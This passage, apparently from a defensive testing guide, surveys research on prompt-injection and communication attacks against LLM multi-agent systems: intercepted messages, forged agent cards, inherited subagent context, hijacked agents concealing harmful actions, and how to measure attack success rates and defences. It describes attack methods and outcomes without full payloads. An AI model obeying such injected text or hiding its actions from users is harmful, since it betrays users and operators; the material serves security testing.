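An attacker who controls the connection between agents can send them hostile messages without compromising any of the agents. *Red-Teaming LLM Multi-Agent Systems via Communication Attacks* (He, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tests this by giving an attacking model access to every message meant for one agent. The attacking model is given the task, but not the other agents' models or how the agents are connected. It reads the intercepted messages, evaluates how well its last attempt worked, and sends the agent new instructions.

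In the targeted version of the attack, the attacker tried to make the system give a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question or add to a piece of code a function that scans the user's folders. In the other version, the attacker tried to make the system refuse the task. All the agents used GPT-4o by default. Across two frameworks, the attack succeeded in 40.7% to 99.3% of cases, depending on the task and how the agents were arranged.

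These rates come from the system's final output. Nobody ran the code with the added function, so the experiment shows that the hostile content reached that output but not that it caused harm. A tester of the office would let the altered message reach the simulated ledger.

The attack also requires access to the connection. If both office agents run inside one program on the company's own server, an outsider has no network traffic to intercept. The risk is greater when agents belong to different companies or exchange messages through someone else's service.

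### An outsider forges a sender

Testing for forgery starts with an ordinary software test. The tester sends the payment agent a message in the assistant's name with no key, then one with the wrong key, and then resends an old genuine message. The software should reject all three before the model reads them. If it accepts the old message, an attacker who has captured one genuine payment request could make the company pay it twice.

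Some agents find each other through a directory, which gives attackers another way to impersonate an agent. Under the A2A (agent-to-agent) protocol, each agent publishes a card with its name, abilities and address. Qiao and colleagues added a copy of a flight-booking agent's card with a different address, and asked GPT-4o and Gemini Pro to choose an agent for 106 booking requests.

The models' choice depended largely on the card's wording. They chose the card with the more positive description about 98% of the time. When one description was the usual text repeated so that it appeared three times, they chose it in 89.6% of cases. However, they preferred the shorter name 96.7% of the time. The test stopped once the model had chosen an address, so it shows that an impostor could attract work but not what the impostor could then do. *Public-Sharing Labels and Verbatim Field Egress in an MCP-to-A2A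 Agent Configuration* (2026) cites A2ASecBench, a benchmark for security tests of agent-to-agent systems, which could save a tester from writing such cases by hand.

### Chain, hierarchy or full connection

He and colleagues ran their interception attack on four arrangements of agents. In the chain, each agent passes its work to the next. In the hierarchy, two pairs of junior agents report to two senior ones, who agree on the answer. In the fully connected arrangement, every agent can write to every other, and a separate model reads the discussion and gives the answer. The table shows results for the AutoGen framework.

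| Arrangement | Agents | Agent under attack | Wrong answer in biology | Function added to code | Refusal in biology |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 3 | Second | 93.1% | 95.2% | 96.3% |
| Hierarchy | 6 | A junior agent | 40.7% | 90.4% | 93.7% |
| Full connection | 3 | Second | 43.9% | 96.3% | 94.9% |
| Random connections | 4 | Second | 51.5% | 82.6% | 89.2% |

The arrangement made a large difference only for wrong answers. He et al. suggest that agents who discuss a question can spot an obviously wrong answer, but don't object to an extra function because it doesn't interfere with the task. Discussion also failed to prevent refusals. Adding more agents does little to stop an attacker whose goal looks compatible with the task.

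Even for wrong answers, the attacker's position may matter more than the arrangement of the agents. When the attacker intercepted the third agent's messages instead of the second's, the success rate in the fully connected arrangement rose from 43.9% to 95.3%, about the same as in a chain. In the hierarchy, intercepting a senior agent's messages instead of a junior's raised it from 40.7% to 67.4%. The arrangements also had different numbers of agents, so the table can't isolate the effect of the connections. A tester should attack every position, starting with those closest to the final decision.

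Two existing software-writing systems also differed in how often attacks succeeded. MetaGPT passes work along a chain, and the attack added the hostile function in 75.7% to 100% of cases, whichever agent it targeted. ChatDev sets a goal and an expected output for each phase. Attacks on its two managing agents never succeeded, but attacks on the technical director and the programmer, which help write the code, succeeded in 45.4% to 69.3% of cases. A fixed output format can stop one agent from passing an attacker's content to another, but only if the content doesn't fit the format.

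A central orchestrator doesn't reliably help either. The false errors in Triedman's experiment worked about as well with an orchestrator as with a fixed order of agents. In the office, the payment agent is last in a chain of two, so no later agent can contradict a hostile message that reaches it.

### How far a message can spread

A short calculation shows when a local hijacking is likely to become a general one. Suppose that each hijacked agent forwards the hostile text once to $k$ other agents, and that the text hijacks each recipient with probability $p$. On average, one hijacked agent then hijacks

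$$R = kp$$

others. Starting from one agent, the expected total after $t$ rounds is

$$1 + R + R^2 + \dots + R^t$$

With $k = 3$ and $p = 0.2$, $R$ is 0.6 and the expected total stays below 2.5. With $p = 0.4$, $R$ is 1.2, and the expected total reaches about 9.9 after five rounds and keeps growing. Halving the number of recipients reduces $R$ as much as halving the chance that each one is compromised, and is probably easier.

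Single runs vary widely around these averages. With $k = 3$ and $p = 0.4$, all three of the first recipients resist in about 22% of runs, and the spread eventually dies out in about 56%. A tester who tries the attack once would therefore be more likely than not to see it die out, even though it would keep spreading in other runs.

In a chain, $k$ is 1 and the attack has to succeed on every agent. The chance of hijacking four further agents is $p^4$, or 41% for $p = 0.8$. Partial histories hampered Lee and Tiwari's attack because one resistant agent could break the chain. When every agent sees the full history, the injected text can still reach the agents after the resistant one.

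The calculation assumes that no agent receives the text twice, that $p$ is the same for every agent, that each recipient is hijacked independently of the others, and that each hijacked agent forwards the text only once. Real systems break all of these assumptions. In a small company, the text soon has few new agents left to reach. If all the agents use the same model, a text that hijacks one will probably hijack the others. The text may become less effective as agents reword it, and an agent that stores it in memory can forward it repeatedly.

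Lee and Tiwari studied how memory affects the spread of hostile text in a simulated town of up to 50 GPT-4o agents, which talked in random pairs. One agent was hijacked at the start. Each agent brought three memories into a conversation, chosen partly by a model's rating of their importance. The hostile text caused that model to rate it 10 out of 10 instead of about 2. It then reached all 10 agents in the smallest town after 4.7 turns on average, and all 50 in the largest after about 11. Without the false rating, it died out after about three turns. A tester who checked only how persuasive the messages were would have missed why the text spread. The agents had no tools, so the experiment measured how far the text spread but not what harm it could do.

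### Subagents that inherit too much

An agent can also create new agents while it works. Such a subagent might search the mailbox while its parent drafts a reply. Cai, Zhang and Hei (2026), in *When Child Inherits*, examined what a subagent receives from its parent, mainly in OpenClaw. They found four weaknesses:

- The subagent can receive a copy of the parent's whole context, including the conversation. Any hostile text in it comes along, and the subagent can pass it to subagents of its own.
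- By default, it can use nearly all the tools, including one that runs commands on the computer, however small its job is.
- Its copy does not update. If the user or the software removes a hostile instruction from the parent's context, the subagent still has it.
- A long-running subagent can shut down another subagent of the same parent, which may be the one that checks for problems.

The attack can spread without any further messages between the agents, so a filter on messages would not detect it. The weaknesses also make each other worse. For example, a hostile email that the assistant has read could reach a subagent that only needs to reformat a date but has permission to run commands.

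Cai and colleagues report working exploits for all four on a standard OpenClaw installation and confirm them with models from five more vendors, so the flaw is in the surrounding software, not in one model. Two other frameworks, Hermes and Agent Zero, create subagents only for single tasks, with instructions set in advance. Hostile text reaches these subagents only if the parent includes it in their instructions, and there is no long-running subagent from which to attack a neighbouring one.

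A tester can check what a subagent inherits from the office assistant without running an attack. The tester puts a harmless code word in the assistant's conversation, gives the assistant a small job that makes it create a subagent, and inspects the subagent's input and list of tools. While the subagent is still working, the tester deletes the code word from the assistant's context to see whether the subagent's copy remains. Cai and colleagues propose giving each subagent only the context its role requires, checking each tool call against that role, and keeping a shared list of withdrawn content that every subagent consults before acting. Limiting the context depends on correct labels for every part of the parent's context, and they leave that labeling to future work.

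### Fourteen attacks and four defences

Each experiment so far has focused on one or two routes. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) compared 14 attacks on one six-agent system that analyses financial documents. An orchestrator directs agents that retrieve documents, run calculations, analyse the results, check compliance and write the output.

Four of the attacks are sent in messages between agents. The hostile message may contain an instruction, imitate the format of a system message, ask for work from an agent outside the normal route, or be so long that it pushes the recipient's own instructions out of its context. Three others target the orchestrator, for instance to make it send sensitive work to the wrong agent or to keep it from stopping a compromised job. The rest use the more familiar routes of user input and tool output.

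Paul and Nandy then added four defences. They signed messages, sanitised everything that entered or left an agent, restricted each agent to the tools its role required, and monitored the traffic for unusual patterns. The table gives the success rate without these defences, with the most effective one alone, and with all four.

| Type of attack | Number | Instructions to the agents only | Best single defence | All four defences |
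|---|---|---|---|---|
| User input | 3 | 19% | 8.4% (sanitising) | 3.8% |
| Tool output | 4 | 43% | 9.5% (sanitising) | 4.6% |
| Messages between agents | 4 | 31% | 2.8% (signing) | 1.2% |
| Control of the orchestrator | 3 | 28% | 4.5% (traffic monitoring) | 3.4% |

Paul and Nandy report an overall fall from 31.2% to 4.2%. The first figure agrees with the rates for the individual attacks, but the last column averages 3.2%, not 4.2%, when each attack counts equally. That column also doesn't fit the stated design of 50 samples per attack, because the rate for four attacks together would have to be a multiple of 0.5%, which rules out 4.6% and 1.2%. There may have been further runs that they don't describe.

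The test bed has more important limits. The study used GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B, all now old, and reported the highest of the three models' rates for each attack, so the original rates may overstate the weakness of any one model. An attack counted as successful if the target agent did something outside its permitted role. This shows a loss of control, but not how many agents the message reached or whether anyone lost money or data. The study also reports a 2.3% false-positive rate for the sanitiser's classifier, but not how many legitimate tasks the system completed with the defences on.

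The attacks were adapted to a less protected system than the one they were used to test. Two researchers wrote the first samples by hand, expanded them with templates, and revised those that failed against the agents' instructions. Paul and Nandy then used a fixed set of 50 per attack and describe no further revision against signing, sanitising or the other defences. A real attacker would keep revising, and they acknowledge that an adaptive attacker might do better. The 4.2% is therefore evidence only that the defences stop attacks written for a less protected system.

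The sanitiser checked every message between agents for hidden instructions and limited its length, yet on its own it left the success rate of attacks through those messages unchanged at 31%. This is hard to explain unless the sanitiser worked only on outside content or the experiment did not test it as described.

### What a signature proves

To sign a message, the sender's software uses a private key to calculate a short code from the message. The recipient's software checks the code with a matching public key. The check fails if anyone has changed the message or if the sender did not have the private key.

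Signing therefore protects well against an intermediary who alters messages and an outsider who forges a sender, provided that the keys stay secret and the recipient rejects anything unsigned. It does not protect against a hijacked assistant, which can still use its own key to sign a fraudulent payment request. An assistant that has not been hijacked may also repeat a false account number, and its signature will still be valid.

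Paul and Nandy nevertheless found that signing cut the success rate of attacks through messages between agents from 31% to 2.8%. They argue that injected instructions cannot forge a signature, but a compromised agent doesn't need to forge one. Their test may have inserted hostile messages from outside, without a valid key, which would explain the drop. In that case it measured interception and forgery, and the result would not apply to a hijacked agent. The size of the drop is also odd, because they credit signing with preventing three of the four attacks but not the overlong message, which worked 28% of the time. If signing did not change that attack's success rate, the average for the four could not fall below 7%.

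A label that names the sender has the same limit. Lee and Tiwari put the sending agent's name in front of each message, and this alone reduced the success of their attack by only 5%. The model still followed text that was labeled as coming from another agent. Labels worked much better when combined with other measures, and adding an instruction never to modify the user's request reduced the success rate to 3%, although only against handwritten attacks.

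The payment agent needs information on where a request's content came from as well as who sent it. Paul and Nandy attach a record of the agents and the task that contributed to each message. If the record also included outside sources, the payment software could require human approval for any account number that came from an email. The software has to write this record itself, because a hijacked model could leave out the email.

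To test signing in the office, the tester should hijack the assistant and let its own software sign the request for £4,800. The signature should pass, and the tester can then check the ledger to see whether anything else stopped the payment. Sending only unsigned messages would test whether the system rejects senders without a key, but not whether it stops a hijacked agent that has one.

### Agents that exchange vectors

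Some experimental systems skip text and let one model pass its internal calculations to another as vectors, which saves the second model from rereading the same material. A text filter can't inspect these vectors, and the second model may lose its protection against injections. Baser, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Latent-in-the-Middle*, tested a model trained to resist injections, which followed 0.4% of them when it read the text itself. When a smaller model read the text and passed on converted vectors, the rate rose to about 30% with most converters and 44.2% with one. The resistant model had never processed the hostile text in the form it was trained on. An attacker with access to the connection doesn't need hostile text. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Out of Sight, Not Out of Mind*, altered the vectors passed between four agents based on Qwen3-4B, and accuracy on school mathematics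 problems fell from 87% to as low as 2.7%. They measured wrong answers, not harmful actions, and their attacker needs access to the system's internals, which an outsider who writes to our employee would not have. A tester of such a system should run each injection twice, once with the final model reading the text and once with it receiving the vectors, because a model that resists an injection in text may still follow it when it receives vectors.

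## What does an attack success rate mean?

The success rates in earlier sections differ partly because researchers counted different things. VeriGrey's 70.7% against GPT-4.1 is the share of injection tasks that worked at least once in a campaign of up to 100 runs, whereas the 4.7% that Hofer and colleagues measured against GPT-5 is the share of single runs that succeeded. To calculate a rate, a tester has to decide what counts as an attempt, what counts as a success and which attacks to include. Depending on these choices, the records of one public competition give rates from 0.5% to at least 50% for the same model.

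### The Indirect Prompt Injection Arena

Gray Swan, a company that tests the security of AI systems, ran the competition for three weeks with US$40,000 in prizes. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times.

The Arena has 41 scenarios. In each, the participant controls one piece of text that an agent will read, such as the body of an email, a comment in a code file or an advert on a web page. Eighteen scenarios use agents that call tools, 15 use coding agents and 8 use agents that operate a computer through screenshots. The conversation up to the hostile text is already written, and the participant can read all of it. The participant knows which harmful action to cause, including the tool and its arguments. After the participant submits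 a text, the agent takes one turn, in which it can call several tools. The participant then sees the response.

The harmful action always resembles the agent's normal work. In one scenario, the user asks for a summary of urgent emails, and the attacker wants the agent to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out.

In 32 scenarios, an attack must pass two checks to succeed. A program checks whether the agent took the harmful action, and a language model judge scores the agent's final reply from 0 to 10 on up to three criteria. One criterion is always that the reply conceals both the injection and the action. Seven other scenarios use only the program, and two use only the judge. The judge doesn't receive the attacker's text, which makes it harder for an injection to hijack the judge too.

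### One competition, several rates

Participants could try a text and see the agent's response before deciding whether to submit the text for judging. After removing exact duplicates, Dziemian and colleagues counted 271,588 attempts and 67,634 submissions. The 8,648 successes are 3.2% of attempts or 12.8% of submissions. The published rates use attempts, so a working attack that nobody submitted counts as a failure.

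The table compares the most and least resistant models by that measure. It leaves out four pilot scenarios from the third row, as the researchers did.

| What the rate counts | Claude Opus 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts that met every condition | 0.5% | 8.5% |
| Attempts in which the agent took the harmful action, whatever it told the user | About 2% | About 16% |
| Scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded | 13 of 37 (35%) | 37 of 37 (100%) |
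| Successful attacks from all 13 models that worked when rerun on this model | 2.5% | 45% |

The second row shows the effect of the concealment rule. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in 16% of attempts, and its reply met the other criteria in about 53% of those, which gives the published 8.5%. For Opus 4.5 the share was 23.7%, so its published 0.5% implies that it took the harmful action in about 2% of attempts. If the office assistant sends £4,800 to a stranger, the company has lost the money even if the summary mentions the transfer, so the second row measures that risk better. Concealment matters more when the user could still undo the harm, for example by restoring a cancelled meeting.

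Opus 4.5 looks 17 times as resistant as Gemini 2.5 Pro in the first row but only about three times as resistant in the third. The first row is closer to what an attacker with one chance faces, and the third is closer to what a patient attacker faces. The third row also depends on how many attempts participants made, about 12,000 on Opus 4.5 and 19,600 on Gemini 2.5 Pro, because more attempts give more chances to break each scenario.

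An average over scenarios can also hide where a model is weak. Attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded in 16.2% of attempts when it operated a computer, compared with 8.9% when it called tools. A model's overall capability is a poor guide to its resistance to attack. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored about 85% on GPQA Diamond, a test of scientific knowledge, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 4.8% of the time against Kimi K2. Across all 13 models, the correlation between capability and attack success rate was weak and could easily have arisen by chance.

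### What happens when the attacker tries again

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, at least one of $n$ attempts succeeds with probability $1-(1-p)^n$, as in the test of the £4,800 transfer. For $p = 0.005$, the published rate for Opus 4.5, an attacker has an even chance of at least one success after about 138 attempts and a 99.3% chance after 1,000. *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026), from the competition's organiser, argues that even 0.5% is serious because an agent may process thousands of outside inputs a day. But most of those inputs are harmless, so $n$ should count only the hostile ones.

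The formula also assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success, which is rarely true. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, tested the effect of repetition in January 2025. Its *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* reports results for five injection tasks against an AgentDojo agent based on the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The average success rate was 57% with one attempt and 80% with 25. Under the formula, a 57% chance per attempt would give a success rate of almost 100% after 25 attempts.

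The table makes the same comparison for two later models. The Opus 4.5 figures come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, which reports a separate Gray Swan test with particularly strong attacks. The Opus 4.6 figures come from VentureBeat, which took them from Anthropic's system card, the document a developer publishes about a model's tests and risks.

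| Model and test | One attempt | Repeated attempts | Prediction if every attempt had the same independent chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, five injection tasks | 57% | 80% after 25 | Over 99.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, strong attacks | 4.7% | 33.6% after 10 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, strong attacks | 4.7% | 63% after 100 | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface, no safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% after 200 | Over 99.9% |

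Repetition helped the attacker in every test, but less than the formula predicts. A likely reason is that the average combines easy and hard cases. Suppose an attack works 1% of the time in one scenario and never in another. The average for a single attempt is 0.5%, but after 1,000 attempts at each scenario the average is about 50%, because persistence achieves nothing in the second. For $m$ scenarios with separate probabilities $p_i$, the correct average is

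$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\left[1-(1-p_i)^n\right]$$

A tester therefore can't calculate the success rate for 100 attempts from the average rate for one attempt. The tester has to repeat the attacks in each scenario and report the number of attempts with the rate.

The separate rates also matter because the average of 57% gives all five tasks equal weight, although their harms differ. In CAISI's test, the agent often followed injected instructions to run a malicious program, which could give an attacker control of the user's computer. Attempts to make it steal large amounts of data succeeded less often, but such a theft would do far more damage than sending a harmless email.

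### What a test with no successes can show

When every attempt fails, the tester can still calculate how high the true rate might be. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which $n$ failures in a row would happen only 5% of the time:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p = 1-0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If 300 independent attempts all fail, the upper bound on the attack success rate is about 1%. To support a claim that the rate is below 0.1%, the tester needs about 3,000 such attempts.

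Nobody broke Opus 4.5 in 24 of the scenarios, but the competition doesn't show that the model is safe in them. If participants had spread their attempts evenly, each scenario would have received about 320. No successes in 320 independent attempts would still be compatible with an attack success rate of up to 0.9%, which is higher than the model's published average.

Even these bounds are too optimistic if the attempts resemble each other. Suppose the tester of the office assistant has a language model write 30 versions of each of ten attack ideas, and all 300 runs fail. If the assistant has learned to distrust fake notices from the finance department, the other 29 versions of such a notice will probably fail for the same reason as the first and add little information.

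If all 30 versions of an idea always succeeded or failed together, the tester would have only ten independent trials, and the upper bound would be 26% instead of 1%. In less extreme cases, a standard approximation from survey statistics gives the effective number of trials:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(v-1)\rho}$$

Here $v$ is the number of versions of each idea and $\rho$ is the correlation between the results of two versions. With $v = 30$ and $\rho = 0.1$, the 300 runs are equivalent to about 77 independent trials, and the bound is about 4%. With $\rho = 0.5$, they are equivalent to about 19, and the bound is about 14%. The tester would learn more from fifty different ideas than from another thousand versions of the same ten, so the variety of generated samples matters for measurement as well as for training.

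The Arena's researchers removed exact duplicates but kept texts that differed by a few words. One participant wrote 63 nearly identical successful attacks, which presented the conversation as a simulation with a fake control panel. These attacks worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. The 50 most active participants accounted for about 88% of all activity.

Dziemian and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of 4.68% to 4.96% for the success rate against agents that call tools. An interval this narrow is reasonable only if the attempts are close to independent, and it greatly understates how much the rate might change with a different group of attackers. A better method would recalculate the rate many times, each time drawing whole participants at random instead of single attempts, so that attempts repeating one person's idea stay together.

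### Are the Arena's rates an upper bound?

Dziemian and colleagues describe their results as an upper bound on how vulnerable an agent is within a single turn, because they argue that real attackers know much less than the participants did. An outsider who writes to our employee can't read the conversation, may not know which tools the assistant has, and doesn't see its response. The models also ran without their developers' filters. Most ran with their reasoning mode switched off, and at least one, Kimi K2, resisted somewhat better with it on.

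Because of these conditions, the same people would probably have succeeded less often against a real product. But 0.5% is an average over participants of very different skill, including beginners' first tries and experts' experiments, so it isn't a limit on what an attacker can achieve. If a few experts succeed 10% of the time and everyone else almost never does, the average can be well under 1%, and a company that relied on it would badly underestimate the risk from one of those experts.

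In CAISI's 2025 evaluation, the strongest existing attack succeeded against Claude 3.5 Sonnet 11% of the time. Specialists from CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks for this model, using some of the user tasks from AgentDojo's office environment. On tasks from that environment that they had not used, the strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in AgentDojo's other three environments. The original 11% was therefore not an upper limit. The model is now old, but testing with any fixed set of attacks can underestimate how often new attacks would succeed.

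The Arena's records support the same conclusion. When Dziemian and colleagues reran attacks that had already succeeded against Opus 4.5, at least half worked on it again. So an attacker who uses one of those texts in the scenario it was written for has a success rate about 100 times the published average. Successes also kept rising roughly in line with attempts, with no sign that participants had run out of weaknesses to find.

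The scoring lowers the rates further because it excludes harmful actions that the agent disclosed and successful attempts that nobody submitted. The agent gets only one turn, so the test doesn't cover attacks that build up over a conversation. The published rates don't limit what a skilled and persistent attacker could do, although "upper bound" is a fair description of how much the attackers knew. Dziemian and colleagues warn against reading the rates as measures of security in real products.

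### Transfer between frontier models

An attacker may not need to develop a new attack for each model. Dziemian and colleagues tested this by rerunning 2,679 successful attacks, up to nine for each combination of model and scenario, on the original 13 models and two others. Of these attacks, 53% succeeded against Qwen3 VL, an open model from Alibaba, and 45% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. The rate was 16% for the newer Gemini 3 Pro and 2.5% for Opus 4.5.

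These rates are much higher than the original ones because every text had already worked at least once. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* describes an earlier Gray Swan competition in which the effect was even stronger. Participants made 1.8 million attacks, and just over 60,000 (about 3%) succeeded. A benchmark built from those data then reached a success rate of nearly 100% against every agent tested. Both figures are correct, but anyone who quotes one should state whether it covers all attempts or a selection of successful ones.

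Success also depended on which model an attack was taken from. The 44 attacks taken from Opus 4.5 worked in 44% to 81% of trials on each of the other models. The 276 taken from Qwen3 VL worked in 25% to 64% of trials on weaker models, but their reported success rate was 0% on Opus 4.5 and 1% on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The 0% may be rounded, since one success in 276 would be 0.36%. Even with no successes, the 95% upper bound on the true success rate would be about 1.1%.

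Dziemian and colleagues suggest that an attack that defeats strong safety training exploits a general weakness in how models follow instructions, while simpler attacks work on weaker models. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* (2026) also reports that attacks transfer mainly from more resistant models to less resistant ones.

Two other explanations could account for part of the pattern. The attacks taken from Opus 4.5 come only from scenarios in which someone broke it, and those scenarios may be easier for every model. Comparing attacks from different models within the same scenario would test this. Participants could also adapt a text that had worked on one model for use against another, so some of the attacks credited to Opus 4.5 may already have worked on weaker models. This would make transfer look easier than it is for an attack developed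 on Opus 4.5 alone.

A tester should be careful about where borrowed attacks come from. If the office assistant runs on a resistant model and the tester uses only attacks collected from a weak open model, the success rate will almost certainly be zero. That result would be little evidence of how the assistant would handle attacks designed for its own model. Hofer and colleagues' gradient-optimised strings rarely transferred to frontier models, but the Arena results show that readable attacks can transfer very well when they come from a more resistant model.

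### Comparing developers' current figures

Developers now use attacks from the Arena in their system cards. Gray Swan planned a new competition every quarter, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses 1,810 attacks from the rounds in the first two quarters of 2026. Anthropic used a different selection to test Claude Opus 5 in July 2026. According to TechFeed, this selection has 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios and replaced an older benchmark on which Claude models had become almost impossible to break.

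Both companies report the chance of at least one success in 15 attempts, averaged over scenarios. The figures from Anthropic's card appear in Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026).

| Model | Anthropic's version, 15 attempts | OpenAI's version, 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% | Not reported |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% | Not reported |
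| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% | Not reported |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 16.5% | Not reported |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% | 27.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Not reported | 8.5% |

Figures within a column are roughly comparable. Opus 5 resisted the attacks in its column much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and GPT-6 Astra resisted those in the other column much better than its predecessor. The 2.0% for Opus 5 and the 8.5% for Astra are not directly comparable because they come from different columns. GPT-5.6 Sol is the only model in both, and its two rates differ by seven percentage points. The different attacks probably explain some of that gap, and the companies may also have tested different versions or settings of the model. OpenAI tested Astra with its safeguards enabled.

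Scaling Astra's figure by the ratio between Sol's two rates gives an estimate of about 6.3% on Anthropic's version, which would still be three times the rate for Opus 5. But a single shared model is weak support for this estimate, because Astra may have learned to resist some techniques more than others. Running Astra and Opus 5 on the same attacks with the same settings would show whether Astra's rate is higher.

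Small differences within a column also need caution. On a single attempt, the rate was 0.2% for Opus 5 and 0.5% for Opus 4.8, or about two successes and six if Anthropic ran each of the 1,130 attacks once. The 2.0% rate after 15 attempts is an average across 28 scenarios, so one scenario could be much less safe than the others. For example, the average would be the same if 15 attempts succeeded 56% of the time in one scenario and never in the other 27.

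Training could also affect the results. Gray Swan gives developers the attacks that worked on their own models and on open ones, so they can train against them, and withholds others for testing. A developer's model may still have been trained on texts that closely resemble the test set. Attacks from a later round, written after the developer finished training, would be a fairer test.

OpenAI's internal results also can't be compared with the Arena's, because OpenAI's own attacking program wrote its attacks. Astra resisted these automated indirect attacks 99.79% of the time, up from 96.23% for its predecessor. Its attack success rate of 0.21% is almost the same as Opus 5's 0.2% for one attempt in the Arena, but this doesn't show that the two models are equally resistant.

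A fixed collection can also make a model look safer than an adaptive attack would. The Arena's attacks succeeded against Opus 4.8 on 0.5% of single attempts. In a coding environment, Gray Swan's adaptive attack program Shade succeeded on 7.03% of single attempts, or 2.09% with Anthropic's safeguards, according to a later report by VentureBeat. The tasks also differed, so the type of attacker may not explain the whole gap. The earlier Opus 4.6 had resisted all 200 attempts in a coding environment, but the newer test may have used a stronger attacker, so these results don't show that Opus 4.8 is worse.

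The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in 129 test scenarios for browser agents. If the scenarios were a random sample of the situations browser agents encounter, the 95% upper bound on the share in which these attacks succeed would be about 2.3%. A different kind of attacker could still succeed more often. A company choosing a model for its office assistant can use either column of the table to narrow its choice. To estimate its own risk, the company would need to attack the complete assistant with texts adapted to its mailbox and tools, and count how many transfers succeed within the number of emails an outsider could plausibly send.

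## What can batch tests show about input validation?

Most of the models in the Arena ran without their developers' filters. A company will usually put its own checks between the mailbox and the model, and it needs to know how much protection they add. A batch test that measures this has to include ordinary content as well as malicious samples.

### How the checks work

A format rule rejects content that isn't in the expected format. For example, the software can require a calendar entry's start time to be a date, so that field can't contain a sentence addressed to the model. The body of an email has no fixed format, so a format rule can't protect it. A format rule will also accept a false account number that has the right number of digits.

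Software can also delete text that a person wouldn't see, such as comments, invisible characters and white text on a white background, but this doesn't remove injections in visible text. A detector may also read different content from the agent. *BrowseSafe++* (2026), a benchmark for agents that use a browser, therefore tests detectors on several views of the same page and counts the attacks they catch in three, two, one or none of them.

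Developers can put delimiters around untrusted text and instruct the model to obey nothing between them. Spotlighting is a well-known version of this. Prompt sandwiching instead repeats the user's request after each tool output. Both defenses rely on the model to follow the developer's instructions over the attacker's, which is what a prompt injection tries to prevent.

A trained injection detector is a classifier, usually a small language model separate from the agent. Its developers train it on harmless text and known injections. It scores each item, and the software blocks any item that scores above a threshold. The method relies on new injections resembling those in the training data.

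A tool filter restricts the agent rather than checking its input, but researchers often test it alongside input checks. Before the agent reads anything from outside, a language model lists the tools that the user's request needs, and the software disables the rest. If the employee asks for a summary of the mail, the office assistant can't message the payment agent, whatever the mail contains. But the filter has to allow that message when the employee asks for an invoice to be paid, and the message can then contain a false account number.

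| Check | Where it can stand | What it leaves uncovered |
|---|---|---|
| Format rules | Structured fields in tool outputs, calendar entries and messages between agents | Free text, and false values in the right format |
| Removal of hidden text | Uploads, web pages, mail and tool descriptions | Injections that anyone can see |
| Delimiters and reminders | Around any text the software adds to the model's input | Text the employee pastes, which arrives as the user's own, and any channel the software doesn't mark |
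| Trained detector | Any entry point where the software can intercept text | Unfamiliar wording, and false claims that contain no instruction |
| Tool filter | Before the run, ahead of all outside content | Harm done with the permitted tools, or with none, such as a misleading summary |

Developers often install a check at only one of several possible points. A detector that reads only tool outputs will miss a poisoned description of the calendar tool and a false note that the assistant's software loads directly from memory. The tester should therefore send each sample through every entry point the company claims to protect.

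Format rules and detectors pass or flag each item, so the tester can run them on thousands of items without starting the agent. Delimiters, reminders and tool filters don't classify content, so the tester has to run the whole agent with and without them to measure their effect.

### Missed attacks and false alarms

A detector can miss an attack or raise a false alarm on legitimate content. Lowering its threshold reduces misses but increases false alarms. Soosahabi and Namsani note that a defender may set the highest false-alarm rate it can tolerate and then look for the best detection within that limit.

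Suppose the assistant receives 10,000 items, of which 10 are hostile. The detector catches 95% of hostile items and raises a false alarm on 1% of the others. It should then give about 9.5 true alarms and about 100 false ones. If $\pi$ is the share of hostile items, $d$ the detection rate and $f$ the false-alarm rate, the probability that an alarm is real is

$$P(\text{hostile} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{\pi d}{\pi d + (1-\pi)f}$$

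With $\pi = 0.001$, this is about 8.7%, so a person who checked every alarm would find roughly eleven harmless items for each hostile one.

The same detector would look far better in many test batches, because they contain a larger share of hostile items. If half the batch is hostile, about 99% of the alarms are real. A report should therefore give $d$ and $f$ separately, so the company can combine them with its own estimate of $\pi$. For half of the alarms in this mailbox to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.1%, and the tester would need thousands of ordinary emails to measure a rate that low.

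False alarms also add up within a task. If the assistant reads 20 harmless items for each request and stops at the first alarm, it will wrongly stop on about 18% of requests when the false-alarm rate is 1% per item, assuming the errors are independent.

### Four defences against VeriGrey

Zhang and colleagues tested four defences with their fuzzer VeriGrey and the black-box baseline, using GPT-4.1 on 31 of AgentDojo's user tasks. The delimiters and the detector covered tool outputs, where AgentDojo's injections arrive. When the detector flagged an output, the software stopped the agent. The table gives the share of runs in which the agent completed the user's task and the share of injection tasks that succeeded at least once in a campaign.

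| Defence | User task completed, no attack | User task completed, VeriGrey attacking | Injection tasks, VeriGrey | Injection tasks, black-box fuzzer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
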